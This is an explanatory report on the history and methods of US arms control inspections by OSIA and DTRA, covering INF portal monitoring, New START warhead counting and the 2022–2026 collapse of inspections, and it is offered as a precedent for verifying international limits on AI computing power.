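# The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's Arms Control Inspections and Their Use as a Precedent for AI Agreements

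## What is DTRA's inspection job, and where did it come from?

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) is an agency of the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025. DTRA works against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, mostly through research, planning and support for military commands. It also sends American inspectors abroad under arms control agreements and accompanies foreign inspectors when they visit American sites. The On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA), which President Ronald Reagan created in 1988, did this work for ten years before DTRA absorbed it. Some people who want international limits on the computing power used for artificial intelligence point to these inspections as a precedent.

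Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, and then judging that evidence. The evidence usually comes from three sources. In a data exchange, each party regularly declares the items the treaty limits and where it keeps them. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which can monitor another state without entering it. In an on-site inspection, inspectors from another party or an international body visit a place the agreement covers.

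None of these works very well alone. Inspectors need a declaration to check their count against, and they see only the site they are visiting. Satellites can detect a new missile base that nobody declared, but they show little of what is under a roof. In 1989 Congress described inspections as a way to "complement and support monitoring by national technical means", in a finding in *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the part of US law on foreign affairs.

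### Why one treaty needed a new agency

The United States proposed on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years before it could carry out many, according to *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, the opening chapter of the official history of the first inspections. Inspection was still limited in 1987. The Stockholm Document of 1986, an agreement among 35 states, let teams of four officers inspect large military exercises, and the host could not refuse. But it capped inspections between the two rival alliances at one per state per year. Five inspections took place in 1987, and the United States carried out one of them.

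On 8 December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Both countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 missiles. The treaty allowed American teams to visit 130 Soviet sites and Soviet teams to visit 31 American sites in the United States and five Western European countries. Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. Because the host had to accompany every visiting team from start to finish, the United States needed people to escort Soviet teams as well as to carry out its own inspections.

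Willford (1997) writes in *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* that the government needed a new agency because no existing one could carry out the inspections. On 15 January 1988 Reagan signed a directive telling the Secretary of Defense to set one up. OSIA was formally established eleven days later, with no staff. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, started on 1 February, and about 40 people joined him a week later in temporary offices in Washington. Some of the officers had served in units armed with the missiles that the treaty would abolish. Others had been military attachés in the Soviet Union, and many of the enlisted members were Russian linguists. The staff had less than five months to train, partly through mock inspections at American sites, before the real inspections began on 1 July.

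In 1989 Congress considered whether the inspectors should belong to the military and decided that they should. Most of OSIA's staff were serving members of the armed forces, the Defense Department flew them to their inspections, and the Soviet teams would be visiting the department's own bases or its contractors' plants. Congress concluded that the arrangement protected sensitive assets and kept costs down. Other parts of government influenced the agency through appointments. *On-Site Inspection Agency*, a 1996 entry in the US Government Manual, records that the Secretary of State had to agree to the choice of director and that three civilian deputies came from the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (then a separate body) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The FBI's first nominee was in charge of counterintelligence, so the government evidently expected some of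 the visiting inspectors to spy.

### More treaties, more people

In May 1990 President George H. W. Bush told OSIA to prepare for more agreements, on conventional forces in Europe, long-range nuclear weapons, nuclear tests and chemical weapons. By Willford's count, the staff grew from 241 at the end of 1990 to 517 a year later and more than 840 by the end of 1996. Much of the growth came from the treaty on conventional forces, which had six official languages and required many inspections. OSIA's European detachment grew from 20 people to 120.

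Planning for this involved a lot of guesswork. In 1989 Congress had an estimate that the treaty on long-range weapons (START) might open about 2,500 locations in the Soviet Union to inspection, compared with 120 for the INF Treaty. When START took effect, the first round of inspections covered a little over 100 facilities, including American ones. The two START figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the estimate counted every place inspectors might visit. Still, the large gap between them is a reason for caution about forecasting an inspectorate's staffing while its treaty is still being negotiated.

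Some of OSIA's new work had little to do with treaties. In February 1992 it sent 38 people to distribute more than 2,200 tons of food and medical supplies in 25 cities of the former Soviet Union, because it had Russian speakers who knew how to operate there. It also coordinated the Pentagon's support for United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq. In 1994 four of its staff helped move over 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to Tennessee.

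The table lists the main agreements that OSIA and DTRA have helped implement. It combines Willford's history with the treaty lists in DTRA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2020 President's Budget* (2019) and on its *On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate* web page. The web page is undated and still describes New START inspections in the present tense, although none has taken place since 2020.

| Agreement | Parties | What it limits or opens to view | Part played by OSIA or DTRA |
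|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | United States, Soviet Union and its successor states | Bans ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km range | Inspection, monitoring at a missile plant, escort |
| Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions treaties (in force 1990) | United States, Soviet Union, then Russia | Cap the size of underground nuclear explosions | Monitoring of tests and escort |
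| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty (1990) | 22 states at signature, later 30 | Ceilings on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and helicopters | Inspection, escort at US sites in Europe |
| Vienna Document (1990, latest version 2011) | 57 states | Opens military units and large exercises to view | Inspection, evaluation visits, liaison |
| START (1991) | United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Limits long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Inspection, monitoring at missile plants, escort |
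| New START (in force 2011) | United States, Russia | Lower limits on the same kinds of weapons | Inspection, escort |
| Open Skies Treaty (in force 2002) | 34 states | Opens territory to observation flights with agreed sensors | Planning US flights, receiving foreign ones |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | Almost every state | Bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction | Escort at US defence sites |
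| Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement (1997) | United States, Russia | Keeps plutonium reactors shut and opens some stored plutonium oxide to monitoring | Monitoring visits, escort |
| Dayton Peace Accords (1995) | Bosnia and its two entities, Croatia, Yugoslavia | Force ceilings and exchange of military information | Training, inspectors and assistants |

### The merger of 1998

Harahan and Bennett (2002), in *Creating the Defense Threat Reduction Agency*, trace the folding of OSIA into a larger agency to Pentagon worries of the mid-1990s that had little to do with how inspections were going. One was terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, a danger that the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway had made clear to William Cohen, who became Secretary of Defense in 1997. Senior officials also thought the department was losing interest in its own nuclear forces, and that its work against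 the spread of weapons was scattered over too many offices.

Cohen's deputy, John Hamre, spent the summer of 1997 deciding which offices to combine. He chose OSIA, the Defense Special Weapons Agency (the military's centre of expertise on nuclear weapons and their effects), the office that reviewed export licences for military technology, and the programme that helped former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. Hamre thought OSIA had "by far the most creative and vibrant bureaucratic culture" of the existing agencies but lacked technical expertise. He considered the Special Weapons Agency highly skilled but stuck in the Cold War. So the merger could also help the inspectors, by giving them more technical expertise. Hamre moved the Special Weapons Agency's arms control technology programme to OSIA before the new agency opened.

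Cohen originally named the agency the Threat Reduction and Treaty Compliance Agency in November 1997. Two months later the head of the planning team recommended the present name, which dropped the reference to treaties. DTRA opened on 1 October 1998 with 2,110 authorised posts and a budget of $1.9 billion. On-Site Inspection was the largest of its eight directorates, with 763 people, over a third of the total, even though the agency's founders mostly had other purposes in mind.

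### Inspecting, escorting and judging

DTRA's inspectors protect the United States against cheating when they go abroad. They can check a state's declaration in person, and a state thinking of hiding something has to consider their visits. They also exercise American treaty rights, which requires having people with the right training and languages ready when a visit is due.

An escort is the host country's team that accompanies foreign inspectors, gives them the access they are owed, and protects what they have no right to see. American escorts must show enough to meet US obligations without giving away military or commercial secrets, so much of the work comes before the visit. In 1992, OSIA took on a programme that helped defence contractors prepare for foreign inspectors and overhead flights. Specialists from several government agencies assessed what a plant might reveal and advised the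 company on protecting classified or proprietary information that the treaty did not cover. Private firms needed this help because several of the treaties covered their factories as well as military bases.

DTRA's role depends on the agreement. Under the INF Treaty and the START treaties, DTRA and its predecessor both inspected foreign sites and escorted foreign inspectors at American ones. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors work for an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and DTRA only escorts them at American defence sites. DTRA has a similar role when the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in the United States, where a defence team accompanies the inspectors to protect the Defense Department's interests.

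Inspectors record facts, but neither they nor escorts have the power to decide that another state has broken an agreement. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025) describes the inspectors' contribution as "first-hand evidence" for the head of the department, and says that the agency gives technical advice to the officials who evaluate compliance. The State Department leads the formal finding. The Secretary of State prepares, with the agreement of the intelligence community and after consulting the Defense Department and others, an annual report to Congress on whether other countries are keeping their arms control commitments. Under *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, that report must also summarise, at least in classified annexes, what the intelligence agencies have concluded about possible violations.

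The same law divides responsibility for directing the inspectors. An interagency group set up by the President works out the policy, the Secretary of State makes recommendations to that group, and the Secretary of Defense passes on the guidance and gives the operational orders. A clean inspection is therefore not a finding of compliance, because the inspectors may have found exactly what the other side declared at one base while the State Department has intelligence about a different one.

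### Training, interpreters, records and money

DTRA maintains a permanent organisation to support the inspections. It says its courses are the US government's only source of arms control treaty training. Its inspectors and escorts attend, along with staff from other agencies and from facilities that foreign teams may visit. Some courses cover the treaties, and others cover the technology and hazards that inspectors will encounter, including rocket motor production, graphite-moderated reactors and radiation safety. DTRA also recruits military linguists trained by the Defense Language Institute, and its own Russian instructors give them daily lessons in technical and treaty vocabulary. In 2019 these instructors were teaching more than 100 linguists and regional specialists.

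The United States prepares its arms control declarations using a database called the Arms Control Enterprise System. It tracks treaty-limited equipment, handles the notifications that parties send each other, and produces the annual data exchanges for New START, the treaty on conventional forces and the Vienna Document. This is difficult because different agreements put similar equipment into different categories, and the totals must be correct under each one. Its planning module manages inspectors' passports, visas and training records.

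Another programme screens the equipment that foreign inspectors bring. Specialists check that each device meets the specifications agreed under the treaty and is not a safety hazard in an American facility. The budget request stresses safety, but checking the specifications should also make it harder to bring in a device that records more than the treaty allows.

DTRA spent $64.6 million on "nonproliferation activities" in fiscal 2018, received $73.6 million for 2019, and requested $71.1 million for 2020, about 12 percent of its base request for operations and maintenance that year. Planners in 1988 had expected the INF Treaty alone to cost more than $120 million a year, so by this measure inspection had become fairly cheap.

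The figure is only a rough guide to the cost of inspection. The budget line covers the inspections, the escorts and all the support just described, but it also pays for stations that listen and sample the air for signs of nuclear tests, and for training border guards and police in other countries, under a programme authorised to work in 88 of them. Those extra items make the figure too high, though it probably also leaves out some inspection costs, because the military services pay the uniformed inspectors. The figure is also hard to update. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency reported a net cost of $1.87 billion for all its work in fiscal 2025, but its summary accounts have no separate line for arms control.

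## How did the inspections work, and what did they establish?

On 1 June 1988, the day the INF Treaty took effect, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other updated lists of their missiles, launchers and support equipment, along with the coordinates of every site and a diagram of the area open to inspectors. The Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Over the next three years, inspectors compared these lists with what they found and watched both sides destroy the missiles.

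### Checking and destroying the INF missiles

Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history, describes the first American inspection. The United States gave 16 hours' notice that a team was coming, without naming the site. Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley's team landed in Moscow on 1 July 1988, waited the four hours that the treaty required, and then chose to inspect Rechitsa, a base in Byelorussia for the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads. The Soviets had nine hours to get the team there. After a briefing from the base commander, the Americans could look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold an item on the list. They could stay for 24 hours but finished in about eight. Kelley and the Soviet escort leader then signed a report, in English and Russian, recording what the team had counted.

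Baseline inspections checked the opening declaration. American teams carried out 114 of them in 60 days, covering 129 sites. Inspectors needed reliable dimensions to recognise treaty items, so a special American team picked one missile and one launcher of each Soviet type at random and measured them. Every later American team used those measurements, and the Soviets did the same with American missiles.

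Elimination inspections began the same summer. Neither side could destroy a missile unless the other's inspectors were present. The United States burned the rocket motors of its Pershing missiles and crushed the empty casings. The Soviet Union blew up most of its SS-20s. The treaty also let each side eliminate up to 100 missiles by launching them in the first six months, and the Soviets eliminated 72 that way. When a base had no missiles left, the other side could confirm this with a close-out inspection.

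Short-notice inspections guarded against the return of missiles by letting each side recheck sites on the list, including ones that had already closed. Each side could carry out 20 of these inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

By 12 May 1991 both sides had destroyed every missile they had declared in 1988 (1,846 Soviet and 846 American), according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). Inspectors watched the destruction, which is strong evidence that the declared missiles are gone but can't show that the declarations were complete.

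### Watching the factory gates

The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the Soviets were still assembling at Votkinsk. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. A factory could therefore have kept making SS-20s and shipped them out as SS-25s.

The solution was portal monitoring, which kept inspectors permanently at the factory's exits. The American negotiators were especially keen on it, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk plant and watched its gates day and night. They could patrol the 4.7-kilometre perimeter but couldn't go inside. Up to 23 of the 30 inspectors allowed there worked for a contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company, under a small group of OSIA officers.

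When a railcar big enough to carry a banned missile left the plant, the American inspectors measured it. From 1990 they could also pull it through CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that measured the missile's second stage inside the canister. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25, so the check depended on a difference of 20 centimetres. Eight times a year they could choose a canister, have it opened and look inside, so the plant's managers could not count on any particular canister staying shut.

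The Soviets might also have hidden a banned missile among the SS-25s already at their bases. For the first three years, the United States could ask them up to six times a year to open the shelter roofs at an SS-25 base and move the missiles into view. The Soviets had six hours to comply, and then had to leave everything in the open for up to six hours so that the United States could observe it by satellite.

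The Soviet inspectors had a less demanding job at Magna, Utah. The United States no longer assembled any missile resembling a banned one, so the treaty let the Soviets monitor a plant that had made Pershing II rocket motors until 1987. The Hercules Corporation still operated the plant, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. Soviet inspectors could stop and measure any vehicle carrying something larger than the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. They used a tape measure and a fixed rod, and decided not to install an X-ray machine.

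### How many INF inspections were there?

The On-Site Inspection Agency's count runs to June 1994.

| Type of inspection | Purpose | By the United States | By the Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the opening declaration | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site had no missiles left | 100 | 27 |
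| Short-notice | Recheck current and former sites | 105 | 105 |
| Portal monitoring | Watch factory exits | 290 | 279 |

The baseline figures are slightly higher than Harahan's, which are 114 and 31. The portal figures can't count separate visits as the others do, because each side kept people at the gates all year. Without the portal figures, the totals are 459 American inspections and 275 Soviet or Russian ones. The short-notice figure of 105 is exactly what the quotas allowed over six years, so both sides used every short-notice inspection they were allowed.

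Counts from other dates are mostly consistent. When the last SS-20s were destroyed in May 1991, General Robert Parker of OSIA put the totals at more than 400 American and more than 230 Soviet inspections, in an account on the Federation of American Scientists website. In a speech in May 2001, as the inspections were ending, Ambassador Steven Steiner gave totals for the full 13 years of 540 inspections by the United States and 311 by the other parties. International Information Programs, a State Department office, published his figures.

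Two other accounts from 2001, from International Information Programs and the Acronym Institute, instead give 851 American inspections and 540 by the other side. These figures are probably a mistake, since 851 is the sum of Steiner's two figures. His American total also agrees with the earlier count of 459, because the quotas allowed each side 80 more short-notice inspections between June 1994 and May 2001, which would bring the total to 539.

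### Counting warheads under New START

The 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year in four categories, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The treaty also gave the Americans a reason to stay at Votkinsk after INF monitoring ended in 2001, the Arms Control Association reported.

New START, which replaced START in 2011, dropped portal monitoring but let inspectors count the warheads actually on a missile. START had assigned a standard number of warheads to each type of missile, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* explains. Under the rules for this count in the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, an American inspection of a Russian missile in a silo would have gone like this.

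The United States notified Russia that a team was coming, and Russia approved the flight plan. The inspectors, at least two of whom spoke Russian, landed at an agreed airport in civilian clothes. Within four hours, the team leader told the escorts in writing which base the team wanted to see.

Russia then had one hour to freeze movements at that base. Its forces could not take away missiles, or any closed vehicle or container large enough to hide one. They also could not open closed silo doors, or start installing or removing warheads. Without the freeze, Russia could have used the team's travel time to correct a false declaration.

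The Russians declared how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried, and the American inspectors picked one missile to check. At the silo, the inspectors confirmed the missile's location with a satellite receiver. Russia supplied the receiver, but the inspectors had already tested it at two known points, one chosen by each side, and sealed it in its case. The reading had to be within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres north to south.

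Inspectors watched the rim of the silo from no more than 50 metres away, starting when the door opened. The Russians removed the missile's front section, which holds the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. They had to show that nothing driven out of the area contained a re-entry vehicle. The Russians could prepare the front section out of sight, but only in a space that the Americans had already searched and whose exits they had sealed or were watching. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the re-entry vehicles from no more than five metres away. Afterwards the team could search the space again, in case someone had removed a warhead and left it there.

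### Counting without seeing the design

By this point the inspectors were standing a few metres from some of Russia's most secret equipment. To make this acceptable, the host could hide the shape and surface of the re-entry vehicles with covers, as long as each vehicle had its own cover and the inspectors could still count the vehicles. Inspectors could look at the covers before they went on, and measure the rigid ones, which should have made it hard to hide two warheads under one cover.

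The annex also lists what a team could bring, down to the number of flashlights. The American list of measuring and sealing equipment is mostly simple tools, such as tape measures, compasses, pocket calculators and tamper-proof seals. Inspectors could not take their own photographs. If they had a question about an object or a building, an escort photographed it with the host's camera from an agreed angle, and both sides signed the print.

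The most sensitive device was a neutron detector, and the rules kept it away from the warheads. The host could use it to show that some other object on the front section was not nuclear. An escort took two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile and averaged them. If that average is *b*, the object passed when its own average reading was no higher than

*b* + 4√*b*, rounded up to a whole number.

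With a background of 100 counts, for example, the limit would be 140. Neutron counts vary at random, typically by about √*b*, or 10 counts in this example, so a harmless object would fail by chance only about once in 30,000 tests. Inspectors could watch the test and choose where on the object to measure, but the test gave them only a number to compare with the limit.

### How much could 18 visits a year reveal?

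Each country could make 18 inspections a year. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides them into ten Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two inspections, at sites with only non-deployed weapons. Together, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020. The quotas allowed 324 in the treaty's first nine years, so the countries had used nearly all of their quotas.

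The 18 inspections a year were a clear drop from START's 28. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ready to START Inspections*, Kenneth Myers, then DTRA's director, told reporters that the inspectors now knew Russian systems well, that the new treaty merged several kinds of inspection, and that there were fewer weapons to check. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that the number of sites fell from 70 to 35, and quotes Admiral Mullen saying that there were almost twice as many inspections per facility as under START. His figure is right only if each Type One inspection is counted as two because it did the work of two older ones. Counting each visit once gives 0.51 inspections per site a year, up from 0.40.

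A small sample can still be a serious deterrent. As an illustration, suppose that a share *f* of a country's missiles carry more warheads than it has declared, and that inspectors check *n* missiles chosen at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest missile, so the chance of catching at least one false declaration is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 10 percent of the missiles are overloaded, ten checks have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one, and thirty have a 96 percent chance. Inspectors can make ten checks a year if they use their full quota of Type One inspections on missiles, so a government that cheated on this scale for three years should expect to be caught.

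Edward Warner, who represented the Secretary of Defense in the negotiations, made the same argument to the Senate without the mathematics. He said each side would know that the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

The formula gives much lower odds of catching small violations. If only 1 percent of the missiles are overloaded, ten checks have about a 10 percent chance of finding one, and thirty have about a 26 percent chance. The formula also assumes that missiles are chosen at random and that a check always reveals an extra warhead. In practice, inspectors picked a base first and then a missile, so a country might try to guess which bases they would visit and cheat at the others.

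Undeclared sites are a bigger problem. Inspectors chose from a list that the other side had written, so these inspections could not find a missile hidden somewhere else, however many there were.

### Ways to look beyond the list

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) mostly visit declared sites. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) escorts them at American defence sites. Some visits are short, but the OPCW continuously monitored the destruction of the last of the US chemical weapons stockpile at Pueblo, Colorado, and Blue Grass, Kentucky. DTRA was still budgeting for escorts there in 2019.

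The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which a member that suspects another of a violation can ask the OPCW to inspect any location in that country, declared or not. In principle, this covers the gap that random checks leave. No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, although DTRA has run a training programme to prepare American sites for one. The right to request one may still deter cheating, but there is no record of how such an inspection would work against a government with something to hide.

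Under the Open Skies Treaty, a member that wanted to fly over another gave at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrived, then agreed on a flight plan with the host. The host could not put an area off limits simply because it was secret. Its representatives joined the flight, and it could insist on supplying the aircraft.

The treaty limited the aircraft's sensors, and cameras could have a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. Teams from other member states examined each aircraft and its sensors before it could be used, and DTRA took part in these certifications. Its staff also flew on American missions alongside the Air Force crew. Any member could obtain copies of the images, so even a country without satellites could get evidence about its neighbours. The flights could cover undeclared sites, but, as with satellites, their sensors could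 not show what was inside a building.

### What happened when the two sides disagreed

Roland Lajoie, OSIA's first director, said in an interview soon after the baseline inspections that they had given the US government more confidence about the particular sites its teams had visited. He cautioned that the system did not allow inspectors to go anywhere at any time.

Inspectors had little power even at those sites. Under New START, if the satellite reading did not match the declared position of a silo, or someone had broken the seal on the receiver, the team noted it in the report and carried on. If the inspectors and escorts could not settle a dispute about the rules, each side could add its own statement. Diplomats then had to resolve the dispute in the treaty's joint commission.

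The most serious access dispute in Harahan's account of the INF inspections was over CargoScan, the X-ray scanner for railcars. The Americans had installed and tested it by January 1990. In late February Soviet officials raised objections about X-ray safety, operating procedures and the storage of the data tapes. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the Votkinsk plant, and the Soviets would not let it go through the scanner. The railcar sat in a building in the American compound for more than a week while the two governments argued.

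On 9 March the Soviets announced that they were moving the missile out. The American commander protested that they were violating the treaty, had photographs taken, and asked them to open the canister, which they did. Later that day two more missiles left without a scan. The Americans inspected those railcars by hand, which provided weaker evidence. The X-ray machine was there because the two kinds of missile looked so similar from the outside.

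Secretary of State James Baker sent the Soviet foreign minister an official protest. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on technical changes that met the Soviet concerns without making the scanner less useful. The scanner was operating by the end of March. The inspectors had shown within hours that the Soviets were denying them a scan, but it took pressure from Washington to start the scanning.

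## Why did most of the inspections stop, and what remains?

The CargoScan dispute of 1990 ended within a month, probably because Washington and Moscow both wanted the INF Treaty to work. In 2022 they argued about access again, this time under New START, and inspections never resumed. So few inspections remain partly because of political disputes and partly because some inspections had finished their work.

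| Agreement | When inspections ended | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test treaties | After the last US test in September 1992 | Neither side had tests left to monitor |
| INF Treaty | 31 May 2001 | The 13-year inspection period ran out |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | December 2007 in Russia | Russia suspended the treaty, then left in November 2023; the United States suspended it a month later |
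| START | December 2009 | The treaty expired |
| Open Skies Treaty | November 2020 for the United States | The United States withdrew |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | July 2023 for stockpile destruction; other inspections continue | The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile |
| New START | March 2020 | A joint pause, then Russia's refusal and suspension; the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 |

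### Inspections that ended on schedule

The INF Treaty allowed inspections for 13 years, but its ban on missiles had no end date. From June 2001 each side had to check compliance with its own intelligence. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile within the banned range. Russia denied it, and the United States had no right to send inspectors. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

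It's hard to know whether inspections would have settled the matter, because they covered listed sites connected with the old missiles, and Russia could have built and tested a new one elsewhere.

The OPCW's round-the-clock inspections of chemical weapons destruction in the United States ended because the work was finished, with the last declared munitions destroyed in July 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention remains in force, and the OPCW still conducts other inspections in the United States.

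### Treaties that governments left

Russia stopped taking part in the treaty on conventional forces in December 2007, during a dispute with NATO over the alliance's expansion and a revised version of the treaty that NATO members had not ratified. It formally remained a party for almost 16 more years but refused inspections and stopped sending data.

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left a year later. In both treaties, the dozens of remaining members carried on without the country that had left, which was not possible under New START because it had only two parties.

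### New START, 2020 to 2026

In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections because of COVID-19. They continued everything else, including about 2,000 notifications a year, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), a brief by American, Russian and German specialists. In February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, they extended it by five years, but no inspections took place during the extension. The total number of inspections was still 328 in February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal account of the dispute.

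The pandemic made inspections difficult, but some continued. On 10–12 August 2020 a Russian-led team inspected an area of northern Germany under the Vienna Document. American forces were in the area, so DTRA sent a liaison team. The agency's *DTRA resumes Arms Control activities in Europe* (2020) describes three months of work on health rules beforehand. Only the liaison team met the Russians, who had no contact with the American troops returning from an exercise. DTRA explained that chemical weapons monitoring in the United States also continued throughout the pandemic because the Chemical Weapons Convention required it.

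These cases show that inspectors could work safely in 2020, but New START inspections required more than these did. Teams had to fly between Russia and the United States and spend time at bases where an outbreak could have put nuclear crews out of action. A joint pause was reasonable in March 2020, but it's harder to explain why it lasted more than two years.

Bugos (2023) reported in *Russia Suspends New START* that the two governments had been discussing how to resume inspections since mid-2021 without reaching agreement. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause. On 8 August it notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. Russia responded by exempting all its facilities under a clause in the treaty's protocol that allows temporary exemptions.

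Each side then set conditions for talks. The United States had already broken off its regular dialogue with Russia on nuclear stability after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In September it said that negotiations on a successor treaty would also have to wait until inspections resumed, according to *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022). The treaty's joint commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo in late November, but Russia called off the meeting just before it began and refused to set a new date.

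In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and by failing to reschedule the commission's meeting within 45 days. The Russian Foreign Ministry rejected the finding on 8 February, which some accounts give as the date of the finding itself. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, but stressed that it was not withdrawing. Russia stopped exchanging data and treaty notifications, but promised to stay within the numerical limits and to continue announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

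The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in stages. In March it withheld its own twice-yearly data, though in May it published its overall totals as a gesture of openness. On 1 June it stopped sending notifications and barred Russian inspectors from American sites. American officials described these restrictions as countermeasures, which are proportionate, reversible breaches that international law permits in response to another country's breach. They offered to lift the restrictions if Russia returned to compliance.

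Russia did not resume participating in New START. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for one year after it expired if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did.

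Putin's offer included no verification. Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon arms control official, criticizes it for this and cites Russia's record of violations. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 also had no verification measures. It was two pages long and had no agreed definitions, and the Deep Cuts Commission notes that the two countries may not even have counted the same weapons. But for most of the time that treaty was in force, inspectors were still visiting the bases under START. A promise to observe New START's limits in 2026 would have had no inspections under another treaty to support it.

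### Russia's case and the American answer

Russia first said that sanctions and visa restrictions stopped its inspectors from reaching the United States, so American teams would have had access that Russian teams did not. The United States replied that the inspectors had visas, that Russia's treaty aircraft had usable routes, and that the teams could also take commercial flights. It also argued that Russia was misusing the exemption clause, which was meant for specific conditions at specific facilities, and Russia had named none.

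By February 2023 Russia's complaints were much broader. Bugos (2023), in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, sets them out:

- The United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine, and Moscow would not treat arms control as a separate matter.
- Ukraine had tried to strike some of the bases that the Americans wanted to inspect, and Moscow said it had American help.
- The United States had converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted under the treaty, in ways Russia said it could not confirm.
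- Future talks would have to take British and French weapons into account.

The travel complaint was a practical problem of the kind that experts had solved at Votkinsk in five days. The two sides could have addressed it at the Cairo meeting, but Russia cancelled the meeting. When Putin later set conditions for returning, he asked for an end to American support for Ukraine and for Britain and France to be included in the talks, which suggests that visas were never the main obstacle.

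The complaint about launch tubes and bombers began before the war, and the two sides had made some progress on it. The United States said the two sides had worked out extra procedures for the launch tubes, which Russia could use once it returned to the treaty.

Russia's objection about its bases was stronger. Any government would hesitate to admit officers from a country that was helping its enemy attack the same sites. But New START has no provision for suspension, only for withdrawal after giving notice. By suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing, Russia could bar American inspectors while preserving a legal limit on American forces.

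The larger change was that Moscow stopped keeping arms control separate from its other disputes with the United States, which was now arming Ukraine against Russia. The two countries had mostly kept them separate since the 1970s, a practice specialists call compartmentalisation. Inspections had continued through earlier periods of bad relations, including the years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

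### What satellites can't count

New START had three limits, and losing the inspections affected them unequally. The Deep Cuts Commission expected satellites and other national technical means to be enough to verify the limit of 800 launchers and bombers, because silos, submarines and aircraft are large and fairly easy to count. It was a little less confident about the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, since an observer also has to know which launchers are loaded. The limit of 1,550 deployed warheads was the hardest to verify without inspections, because the warheads are under the missile's nose cone and a missile with one looks much like a missile with several.

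The State Department's judgments became less certain over time. It thought Russia was likely under the warhead limit at the end of 2022. For 2024, it found that Russia had probably been near the limit for long periods and "may have exceeded" it slightly at times. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis of the treaty's expiry, attributes this finding to national technical means, since no inspector had visited a Russian base for four years.

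The finding is weak evidence of cheating. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so loading a few more onto a single missile would have put Russia over. The State Department also reported that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. The suspension deprived the Americans of Russia's declared numbers and the chance to spot-check them, though even with inspections they could not have confirmed the total directly.

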